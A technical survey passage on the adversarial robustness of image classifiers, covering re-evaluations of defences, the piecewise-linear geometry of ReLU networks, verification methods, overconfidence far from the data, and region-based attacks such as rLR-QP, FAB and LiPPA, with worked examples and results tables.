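| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
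|---|---|---|---|
| Leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Leading CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain became a small loss. The earlier ImageNet figure of 59.56% is therefore the safer one to quote.

A much larger correction concerned "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that does not use adversarial training. It feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers with an operation called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. Changes computed to make the network classify an image as a cat also looked like a cat to people, which researchers had often taken as a sign of real robustness.

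Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise masked the gradient. They computed adversarial examples on a copy that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, and transferred them to the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255 as they strengthened the attack:

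| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more samples per gradient and a margin loss, and tuning the steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every technique in the table predates the defence. Zhang and colleagues also used an existing test to check the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time.

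Their own first report understated the defence's robustness because a bug let the attack make perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, discovered the bug. For the corrected version, they saved the finished adversarial images and used a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and measure the defence's accuracy on the images.

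## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

A gradient describes a network only close to one input. For a ReLU network, anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how far from that input the description holds, because the network divides its inputs into regions and is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each one.

### From on and off units to one affine map

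A hidden unit outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. If t is positive, the unit is on and outputs t; if t is negative, it is off and outputs zero. Both outputs are linear in t, so the whole network is affine across any set of inputs for which no unit switches on or off.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out this affine function for fully connected networks. Let Wₗ and bₗ be the weights and constants of layer l. Let Dₗ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on at the input x and a 0 for each unit that is off. For an input z with the same units on, the values of t in layer l are Vₗz + aₗ, where

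V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁,

Vₗ = WₗDₗ₋₁Vₗ₋₁ and aₗ = WₗDₗ₋₁aₗ₋₁ + bₗ.

The class scores at the output layer are then f(z) = Vz + a. With two hidden layers, V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Computing V and a takes only slightly more computation than running the network on x.

The formula holds wherever every unit stays in the state it has at x. This region, Q(x), consists of all z for which

Every input z in the same linear region as x satisfies (Vₗz + aₗ)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i that is on at x, and (Vₗz + aₗ)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every unit that is off.

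Each hidden unit gives one inequality with a flat boundary, so Q(x) is a polytope, a convex region that has flat sides and may extend to infinity. N hidden units have 2ᴺ possible on/off patterns. Many of these never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Croce and colleagues extended the construction to the layers that image networks use. Convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation (after training) are affine. Skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, are affine too, so none of these adds an inequality. Max-pooling passes on the largest value in a small group, so it is affine as long as the same member of the group stays the largest. This condition adds three inequalities for a group of four values.

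Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) point out in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* that the gradient of the loss at any input in a region is therefore a combination of the rows of the same matrix V, which has one row per class. The gradient contains no information about neighboring regions. With two classes, it has the same direction for all inputs in the region with the same correct label, so FGSM computes the same perturbation for all of them.

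### The smallest change inside one region

Within a region, the attacker's search for the smallest change becomes a standard problem. Take a region Q(u), which may or may not contain the input x. Let y be the correct class, k a rival class, and vₖ the row of V for class k. The attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with (vₖ − v_y)·(x + δ) + aₖ − a_y ≥ 0 and x + δ in Q(u).

The first condition requires the rival class's score to be at least as high as the correct class's, and the second keeps the altered input in the region where the linear formula is valid. For images, the attacker also requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which only adds flat sides to the set of allowed inputs. The attacker repeats the search for each rival class and keeps the smallest change.

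All the conditions are linear inequalities. For the ℓ2 norm, minimising the squared length gives a convex quadratic program. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can add a variable r, require −r ≤ δᵢ ≤ r for every i, and minimise r, which gives a linear program. Minimising the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, also gives a linear program. Solvers find the exact optimum of such problems efficiently. Some regions have no solution because the decision boundary does not pass through them.

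Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose margin between the correct class and its only rival is

g = 2 − max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂).

At the input (0.5, −0.5), the first unit is on and the second is off, so the margin in this region is 2 − x₁, which is 1.5 at the input. The network has four regions:

| Region | Margin | Nearest boundary point | ℓ2 distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
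| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 (contains the input) | 2 − x₁ | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 − x₁ − 3x₂ | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.95 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 − 3x₂ | (0, 0.67) | 1.27 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | none | none |

The smallest change that alters the label moves the input into the neighbouring region. DeepFool, which follows the gradient at the input, would stop at (2, −0.5) with a perturbation 58% longer than necessary.

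FGSM does worse. The second unit is off at the input, so small changes in x₂ have no effect and the gradient of the margin is (−1, 0). With ε = 1, FGSM moves to (1.5, −0.5), where the margin is still 0.5, so the attack fails. An ℓ∞ change of 0.75 is enough, because the margin at (1.25, 0.25) is 2 − 1.25 − 0.75 = 0. Taking more steps from the same starting point doesn't help, since the gradient with respect to x₂ stays at zero.

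PGD with a random start succeeds only if it starts where both units are on. If the first unit is off, PGD raises x₂ to its limit of 0.5 and gets stuck with a margin of 0.5, even though nobody designed this network to mask its gradients. A start drawn uniformly from the allowed square has both units on with probability 3/16, or 19%. With ten restarts, PGD finds the adversarial example 87% of the time.

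### Why the whole problem is hard

An attacker could find the smallest perturbation overall by solving these programs in every region, but there are far too many regions. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that works on all networks.

A ReLU network can encode the 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause combines three variables, such as "A or not B or C". If 1 represents true and 0 represents false, the unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Another term, min(x, 1 − x), penalises values between 0 and 1 for each variable x, and ReLU units can compute it too. For inputs from 0 to 1, the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause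 is true.

If we treat the sum as a margin and set every variable in the input to 0.5, an adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that quickly found the smallest perturbation for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle. Its designer knows in advance which puzzles have solutions, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verification programs.

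### Exact methods and what they cost

Exact methods either find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLU units. It splits a unit into on and off cases only when it can't resolve the unit otherwise.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a switch s, which must be 0 or 1. If t is known to lie between p < 0 and q > 0 for all allowed inputs, the conditions

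h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ q·s, h ≤ t − p·(1 − s)

force h to equal max(0, t). With s = 1 they reduce to h = t, and with s = 0 to h = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switches. Croce and Hein note that this approach does not scale to large networks.

The amount of computation depends less on the total number of units than on how many can switch within the budget. In the two-unit example, neither unit can switch at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, so the allowed square lies in one region. The smallest margin is then 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is enough to prove robustness without any search. One of the competition's benchmarks makes problems harder by rewriting a network so that more units can switch, while keeping its output the same for every input.

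The best current programs use branch and bound. When a guaranteed lower bound on the margin is too loose to prove robustness, they split the problem in two, for instance by fixing one unit on in one half and off in the other, and compute tighter bounds for each half. A single bound can cover many regions at once. In the example, with a budget of 0.6, x₁ is at most 1.1 and x₂ at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 2 − 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 in all four regions.

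Verification methods have advanced considerably. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per property. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

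That success rate is weak evidence of how well verification works on large image classifiers, because the organisers and participants chose problems that fit within time limits. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of those allow changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their budget is only 1/255. The programs can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

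A better indication comes from six convolutional networks that one of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, trained specifically to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Most of these involved CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255:

| CIFAR-10 network and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proven robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
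|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, it is unclear which network is more robust. Because some images remain undecided, the wider network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the narrower network's from 66.0% to 72.6%. At 8/255, few images remain undecided, but the proven accuracy is far below the 73.7% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack at the same perturbation size.

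### Confidence far from the data

The same geometry makes ReLU networks very confident about inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this by multiplying an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a straight line from the origin:

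1. The line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again later. Since there are finitely many regions, beyond some point the line stays in one region forever.
2. In that region, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. The differences between the scores therefore grow in proportion to α.
3. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. It then holds for almost every x, except in directions where two classes tie for the largest slope. In the two-unit example, the margin along the line (α, α) is 2 − 4α, so at α = 3 the network is 99.995% confident in the rival class. Along (−α, −α), however, both units are off, so the margin stays at 2 and the confidence stays at 88%. The condition fails in this region because both classes have the same row in V. Hein and colleagues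 consider such identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all the scores by a constant, only delays the effect. RBF networks avoid it because their scores fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far enough from all training points.

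Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of uniform noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images are invalid because they have pixel values above 1, and the theorem does not strictly apply to a bounded range of inputs. But after the researchers clipped the values to between 0 and 1, at least 98.7% of the images on each dataset still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so these images are mostly white.

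They also tried to fix the problem through training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise, and an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised this to 100%. Training the network to give every class equal probability on noise lowered its average confidence on noise to 10%, but the attack still raised it to 98.5%. Training on the attacked noise itself lowered the confidence under attack to 11.2%. But scaling the noise by a median factor of 45.3 still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts. The training also did little to help detect adversarial examples made from real photographs. In a random pair of one ordinary and one adversarial image, the ordinary image had the higher confidence only about 51% of the time.

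### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replied that the problem comes from using a single set of weights. They keep the trained network up to its last layer, which turns an input into a list of features φ, and replace the last layer's weights with a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix S. For two classes, averaging the predictions over this distribution gives a confidence of approximately

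σ(|z|), where z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀSφ)

and σ is the logistic function. Far along a line, the features grow in proportion to α. The numerator then grows like α, but so does the square root, and z approaches a constant. If λ is the smallest variance that S has in any direction, the confidence in the limit is at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) ).

This follows because μ·φ is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖, while φᵀSφ is at least λ‖φ‖².

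The bound is more useful when λ is larger. With ‖μ‖ = 2, it is 96% for λ = 1 but indistinguishable from 100% for λ = 0.01. However, a larger variance also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. In the two-unit example, if the two output weights vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the confidence along (α, α) is limited to 98.9%. A variance of 9 lowers that limit to 82%, but it also reduces the confidence at the original input from 82% to 75%.

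Kristiadi and colleagues proved the bound only for two classes, and tested it on networks with more. They obtained the distribution over the weights with a Laplace approximation, which centres the distribution on the trained weights and sets its covariance from the curvature of the loss at those weights, so the network needs no retraining. The table shows the average confidence on uniform noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000. "All layers" means that the Laplace approximation covers every layer, and the last column is for a network whose final layer is replaced with a Gaussian process.

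| Training data | Ordinary network | Last layer only | All layers | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 43.1% |

The last-layer method worked best on three datasets but failed almost completely on MNIST. The test somewhat favoured the Laplace methods, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by rewarding high entropy on uniform noise.

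The remedy does not remove adversarial examples. In the two-class formula, z always has the same sign as μ·φ, so the Bayesian network assigns every input the same label as the original. Kristiadi and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves accuracy, but it also means that the Bayesian network misclassifies every adversarial example that the original does. Its confidence in the wrong label may fall only slightly, since an adversarial example is close to the data and its features need not be large. In the two-unit example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can reach (1.5, 0.5), where the original network is 73% confident in the wrong class. With a variance of 1 for each output weight, the Bayesian version is still 67% confident.

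## The randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, an attacker can solve exactly for the smallest successful perturbation. Croce and Hein's 2018 attack, rLR-QP, does this in one region after another and keeps the smallest perturbation it finds. A realistic network has too many regions to check them all, so the main design problem is choosing which ones to check. A later version for larger networks showed that PGD and the CW attack had greatly overestimated an adversarially trained MNIST network's robustness to ℓ2 perturbations.

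### Why the attacker can't walk from region to region

An obvious plan is to find the best point in one region, cross into the next region along the decision boundary, and repeat. This sometimes works in the two-unit example, where the margin is 2 − max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂) and the input is (0.5, −0.5). In the region with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, the best point is (0, 0.67), which lies on the wall x₁ = 0. The only region across that wall contains the best point overall, (0.8, 0.4).

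In an image network, however, the best point in a region typically lies where many walls meet. Each wall marks where one hidden unit switches on or off. If the point lies on k walls, any combination of those k units could switch, so the region could have up to 2ᵏ − 1 neighbours there, which is over a million for 20 walls. Croce and Hein add that even an attacker who could check all the neighbours might find only larger perturbations in them, and would then need another way to continue.

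The plan can also fail when the best point in a region is not on a wall. In the two-unit example, the best point in the region containing the input is (2, −0.5), well inside the region. Nothing there indicates that a much smaller perturbation exists on the other side of x₂ = 0.

### The 2018 algorithm

rLR-QP instead draws random points and solves the problem in whichever region each point falls. With the settings that Croce and Hein used, it works as follows:

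1. Run DeepFool to get a first adversarial example. This usually lies slightly past the decision boundary, so search the line back to the original image, halving the interval each time, for the point where the label changes. If DeepFool fails, search the line between the original image and the all-zero image.
2. Solve for the smallest perturbation in the region that contains the original image. Keep this perturbation or the one from step 1, whichever is smaller, and put ten copies of it in a working set.
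3. Explore. Draw ten random points around each of the ten perturbed images in the set, at a distance of at most u, the length of the best perturbation so far. Solve the problem in the region of each point. If a result is less than 1.5 times as long as the best and shorter than the longest perturbation in the set, it replaces that one. Do this five times.
4. Search locally. Draw ten random points around the best perturbed image only, and solve the problem in their regions.
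5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a maximum distance of u/2, and then again with u/3.

Each pass through steps 3 and 4 draws 510 points. Over three passes, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions, including the original, and skips any it has already checked. The working set lets the search continue from perturbations somewhat worse than the best, so that it does not concentrate on one area too early.

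The attack draws each point's distance from the centre of the ball uniformly between zero and the maximum. Drawing points uniformly from the whole ball would be a poor choice in high dimensions, because almost all of them would land near the surface. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, half of the points would be more than 99.9% of the way from the centre to the surface. The random draws also favour large regions. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage because a limited number of checks then covers more of the input space.

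In the two-unit example, the random search starts from (2, −0.5). A random point drawn around it has a 20% chance of falling in the region that contains the best perturbation. The first round of exploration draws 100 such points, so it is almost certain to find that region.

The examples that rLR-QP finds lie on the decision boundary, but an attacker who wants a confident error can require the wrong class to lead by κ, as in the CW attack. This condition is still linear, so the same solver works. In the two-unit example, a lead of 5 increases the required perturbation from 0.95 to 2.53.

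### How close it came to the best possible perturbation

Croce and Hein first tested rLR-QP on two MNIST networks small enough for mixed-integer programming to find the smallest perturbation exactly. One had 50 hidden units and the other had 65 across two layers. The table shows how long each attack's perturbations were relative to the optimum on 50 test images. L-BFGS is the attack Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

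| Attack | 50 units, mean | 50 units, worst | 65 units, mean | 65 units, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rLR-QP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CW | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

rLR-QP found the optimum for every image. It took about 2 seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second, while Croce and Hein's own implementation of the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds. CW came close on most images, but its perturbations were up to 45% too long on others. These networks are tiny, however, and 1,531 regions may be a large share of the relevant ones. The attack also cannot tell when it has found the optimum. Only the exact method showed that here.

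For larger networks, Croce and Hein could compare rLR-QP only with other attacks. They used fully connected networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and trained each design both normally and adversarially on three datasets. One of these was the German Traffic Sign dataset (GTS), which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. The table shows how much longer CW's ℓ2 perturbations were than rLR-QP's on average:

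| Data and training | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.9% | 2.1% | −1.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 6.6% | 1.3% | −0.3% |
| GTS, ordinary | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| GTS, adversarial | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8.0% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

rLR-QP did better on average in 16 of the 18 experiments. In one of the other two, the adversarially trained MNIST network with ten layers, CW found no adversarial example for 12.2% of the images. The averages leave those images out, which favours CW, so Croce and Hein count only the remaining experiment as a defeat.

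The advantage mostly shrinks as the networks get deeper, especially on MNIST and GTS. This may be because a fixed number of checks covers a smaller share of the regions in a deeper network. But Croce and Hein also searched more thoroughly on the single-layer networks, where they tried every wrong class, than on the deeper ones, where they tried only the class that DeepFool had reached.

CW and rLR-QP also differed much more on individual images than on average. On one image, CW's perturbation was five times as long as rLR-QP's, and on another it was 27% as long. To see whether a longer search would help, Croce and Hein took the 79 images on which CW had done clearly better against the adversarially trained MNIST network with one layer. They ran rLR-QP seven times in a row, starting each run from the previous result. By the end, it had beaten CW on 24 of them. CW's perturbations were still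 7% shorter on average, down from 13.5% after the first run. The first run had therefore stopped well short of the optimum on some images.

### Scaling the attack up

The 2018 program ran on CPUs, used the commercial solver Gurobi, and stored each region's conditions as a matrix with one row per hidden unit and one column per input value. For a CIFAR-10 network with 2.9 million units, that matrix would have almost 9 billion entries and take about 35 gigabytes. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the attack in 2019 so that it runs entirely on a GPU and needs little more memory than the network itself.

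The first change was to the starting point, which no longer depends on DeepFool. The new version takes the wrong classes with the highest scores and, for each one, finds the nearest training image that the network correctly assigns to that class. It then searches the line between that image and the original for the point closest to the original that the network labels differently. The attack used 5 starting points per image on MNIST, 15 on GTS and 3 on CIFAR-10, and checked up to 400 or 500 regions from each.

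They also replaced the two kinds of search with a single local one. The decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a better point is probably close to the current best one. The attack therefore draws the distance of the next point as

‖δ‖ · Xᵞ,

where δ is the best perturbation so far, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 6 or 9. With γ = 6, half of the points lie within 1.6% of the distance to the original image. In 80% of draws, the point lies on the side facing the original image. Values of γ between 3 and 9 gave similar results on MNIST, but γ = 1, which spreads the points as in the 2018 version, did much worse. On the ordinary GTS network, about 15 regions were enough to get almost the final result. Some regions there were large enough to contain two visibly different images that both lay on the decision boundary.

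#### Rejecting a region early

Most regions contain nothing better than the current best perturbation, so the attack saves a lot of time if it can reject them without solving the whole problem. Write the problem as minimising ½‖z − x‖² over images z with Az ≤ b, where each row of A holds one condition. Give each condition a penalty weight μᵢ ≥ 0 and define

q(μ) = min over z in [0, 1]ᵈ of ½‖z − x‖² + μ·(Az − b).

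If z satisfies all the conditions, the penalty term is zero or negative. So for any weights, q(μ) is at most half the squared length of the smallest perturbation in the region. The solver adjusts the weights to raise this lower bound. Once q(μ) exceeds ½‖δ‖² for the current best δ, the region can't contain an improvement, and the attack moves on to another region.

Suppose the attack on the two-unit network has already found the perturbation of length 0.95 and now checks the region with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. To change the label there, x₂ must rise from −0.5 to at least 0.67. This change of at least 1.17 already exceeds 0.95, so the attack can reject the region without working out what x₁ should be.

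Each step of the solver has two parts:

z = clip(x − Aᵀμ), then μ ← max(0, μ + s(Az − b)),

where s is a step size and clip returns pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The weight on a condition rises while z violates it and falls otherwise. Croce and colleagues used an accelerated form of this method and stopped after 500 steps, which usually gives only an approximate solution. They therefore ran the network on each result to check the label. If the label had not changed, they tried moving further in the same direction, as long as the perturbation stayed shorter than the current best.

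#### Using the matrix without storing it

The solver needs only the products Az and Aᵀμ, not the entries of A. Each row of A is, up to sign, the derivative of one hidden unit's input with respect to the image, except for the rows that encode the decision-boundary condition and some extra conditions for max-pooling. Multiplying by A therefore takes one forward pass through the network with its on/off pattern held fixed, and multiplying by Aᵀ takes a forward and a backward pass. Automatic differentiation software provides both operations, as Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products. The new solver was roughly 1,000 times faster than the old one.

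The attack is thus gradient-free only in the sense that it never follows the gradient of a loss on the network. A saturated softmax therefore does not affect it, and the attacker does not have to tune a step size for each network. The attack still uses automatic differentiation, which PGD uses to compute its gradients, to describe each region, and its solver follows the gradient of q. But q belongs to a convex problem, so any local maximum is also a global one.

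### The main finding

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on networks for MNIST, GTS and CIFAR-10, with 500 test images for each. They trained each network normally, against ℓ2 attacks, or against ℓ∞ attacks, and measured robust accuracy at five ℓ2 budgets. The largest difference between the attacks was on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues:

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 10,000 restarts | CW, 100,000 steps | DeepFool | Linear-region attack |
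|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2.0, the linear-region attack left the network with almost none of its accuracy, while the strongest of the other attacks left it with more than half. The network was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, which kept 0.2% accuracy at the same budget. Earlier researchers had attacked this network with eleven methods and, counting the most successful one for each image, reduced its accuracy to 35% at a budget of 1.5. The linear-region attack alone reduced it to 25.8%.

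This doesn't contradict the ℓ∞ robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported, because the two budgets allow different changes. Their training allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, an attacker can turn four black pixels white, changing each by 1.0. Conversely, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 8.4, far outside the ℓ2 budget. The training had given the network no protection against concentrated changes. The attack exposed a measurement error, since other attacks had made ℓ∞ robustness appear to carry over to ℓ2.

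The same thing happened with networks trained to be provably robust to small perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, one such MNIST network, trained for the ℓ∞ norm, kept 27.0% accuracy against PGD with 10,000 restarts, 41.2% against CW and 4.8% against the linear-region attack. The proofs still held, because they covered only much smaller perturbations.

### Where it did not win, and what it cost

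Croce and colleagues also measured how far each attack's robust accuracy was above the lowest figure that any of the attacks achieved. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, with the worst case in brackets:

| Data | PGD, 10,000 restarts | CW, 100,000 steps | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 (50.4) | 16.8 (61.2) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| GTS | 2.4 (12.6) | 1.7 (4.2) | 0 (0) |
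| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.4 (1.8) | 0.6 (1.4) |

On CIFAR-10, CW was slightly better on average, by only about one image in 500. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks were so easy to fool that even weaker attacks found nearly optimal perturbations. The linear-region attack's worst result was on the ℓ2-trained MNIST network, where it left 41.6% accuracy at a budget of 2.5, compared with 36.6% for PGD. PGD therefore seems to do well when the network was trained against the same norm as the attack, but can greatly overestimate robustness when it wasn't.

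On the largest network, with 2,883,593 units, the attack performed about as well as PGD with 1,000 restarts. The biggest difference was 3 points in the attack's favour, measured on only 100 images. The test shows that the attack can run on a network of this size, but not that it finds many adversarial examples there that PGD misses.

The attack was also very slow. Attacking a CIFAR-10 network with about 375,000 units on 500 images took 150 hours on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. CW took 55 hours, and DeepFool took less than a minute. PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours per budget, so all five would take 90 hours. The other three attacks look for the smallest perturbation, so one run covers every budget.

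### Smooth activations

The method requires every layer to be affine or piecewise affine. The largest ReLU network in the 2019 tests did not meet this condition because it divided each image by the standard deviation of its own pixels. Croce and colleagues replaced this step with division by a constant, which did not affect the network's performance.

Smooth activation functions are a bigger obstacle. For example, GELU outputs t·Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stays within 0.17 of max(0, t), but it is curved, so a network that uses it has no regions where a linear formula is exact. An attacker could still solve the same problem with an approximate formula, but the result would not be the optimum for any region, and the early rejection would be unreliable.

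A smooth activation can also make the exact method less necessary. With GELU in place of ReLU in the two-unit example, the second unit has a slope of 0.13 at x₂ = −0.5, so FGSM with ε = 1 now raises x₂ as well and changes the label. But GELU doesn't always help the attacker, because its slope is negative below about −0.75. At x₂ = −1, following the gradient would lower x₂, away from the nearest adversarial example.

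### Later attacks

Later in 2019, Croce and Hein, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept the local linear formula but dropped the region's walls. Their attack, FAB, uses the formula even where it may be wrong and computes a new one after each move:

1. At the current point, treat the network as linear and find the nearest boundary with another class, as DeepFool does.
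2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, and move to a weighted average of the two projections. The original image's weight is at most 0.1 on small images.
3. When the label changes, record the perturbation if it is the shortest so far, move a tenth of the way back towards the original image, and continue.

DeepFool stops at the first label change, whereas FAB follows the boundary towards the original image. FAB also works with smooth activations because it needs only gradients of the scores.

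Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five ℓ2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, 37.0% under the linear-region attack, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.1% under CW. Accuracy under FAB was at most 1.6 points above the lowest result, while accuracy under the linear-region attack was up to 13.6 points above it. With ten restarts FAB still averaged 36.4%, and it took about 20 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The linear-region attack could hardly run on the ImageNet networks in the same paper, where PGD was slightly better than FAB under ℓ2.

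FAB was also very effective against the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, so an attacker doesn't need exact regions to expose that network's weakness under ℓ2. Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failure there to gradient masking, and FAB's success to its use of the score gradients' direction but not their size. But like PGD, FAB depends on random restarts to switch on the second unit in the two-unit example.

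AutoAttack includes FAB but not the older linear-region attack. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the older attack's public code, *linear-region-attack*, lists no changes after August 2020.

*Linear Program Powered Attack* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2021) describes a more direct successor, LiPPA. It solves a linear program for the best ℓ∞ perturbation in a region, takes small gradient steps until a unit switches on or off, and then solves again in the new region. It therefore chooses regions by following a gradient rather than at random. On 1,000 MNIST images, LiPPA found errors on 11.9% for one adversarially trained network and 4.5% for another, compared with 10% and 3% for the best of PGD, the two region-based attacks and a time-limited exact solver. On four networks trained for provable robustness, it found slightly fewer errors than those methods. Successful attacks usually took no more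 than about a second, so an attacker can give up early on the remaining images.

Seck and colleagues also counted regions near MNIST images, which may help explain why checking a few hundred regions can be enough. For a network with two layers of 100 units, they sampled random points with each pixel changed by at most 0.05. An average of 25 units switched, which would allow over 20 million combinations. However, the points fell into only 541 regions, compared with 198 for an adversarially trained network and 14 for a provably robust one. These counts are lower bounds, because a few thousand points cannot reveal millions of regions. Still, many points landed in the same regions, so some regions must be fairly large.

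Research from 2025 and 2026 uses similar geometry for other purposes. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) studies "tropical" convolutional networks, which resist the Carlini-Wagner attack when it uses plain gradient descent. The paper bounds the number of linear pieces in a tropical bisector, which is the set of points equally far from two given points under a piecewise-linear distance. It also proposes an attack that works against these networks.

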